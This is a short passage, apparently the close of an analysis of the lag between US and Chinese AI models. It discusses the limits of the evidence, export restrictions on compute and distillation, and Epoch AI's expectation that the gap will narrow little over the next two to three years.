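These judgements rest mainly on one index and about a dozen Chinese models, and the steady period is only ten months long. The next few releases should be more informative, because the new restrictions could reduce both compute and distillation. Epoch AI expects little narrowing over the next two to three years. It also says the lags could separate again if US companies use their best models to speed up their own research, because the capability gap could then widen while the compute gap stays the same.
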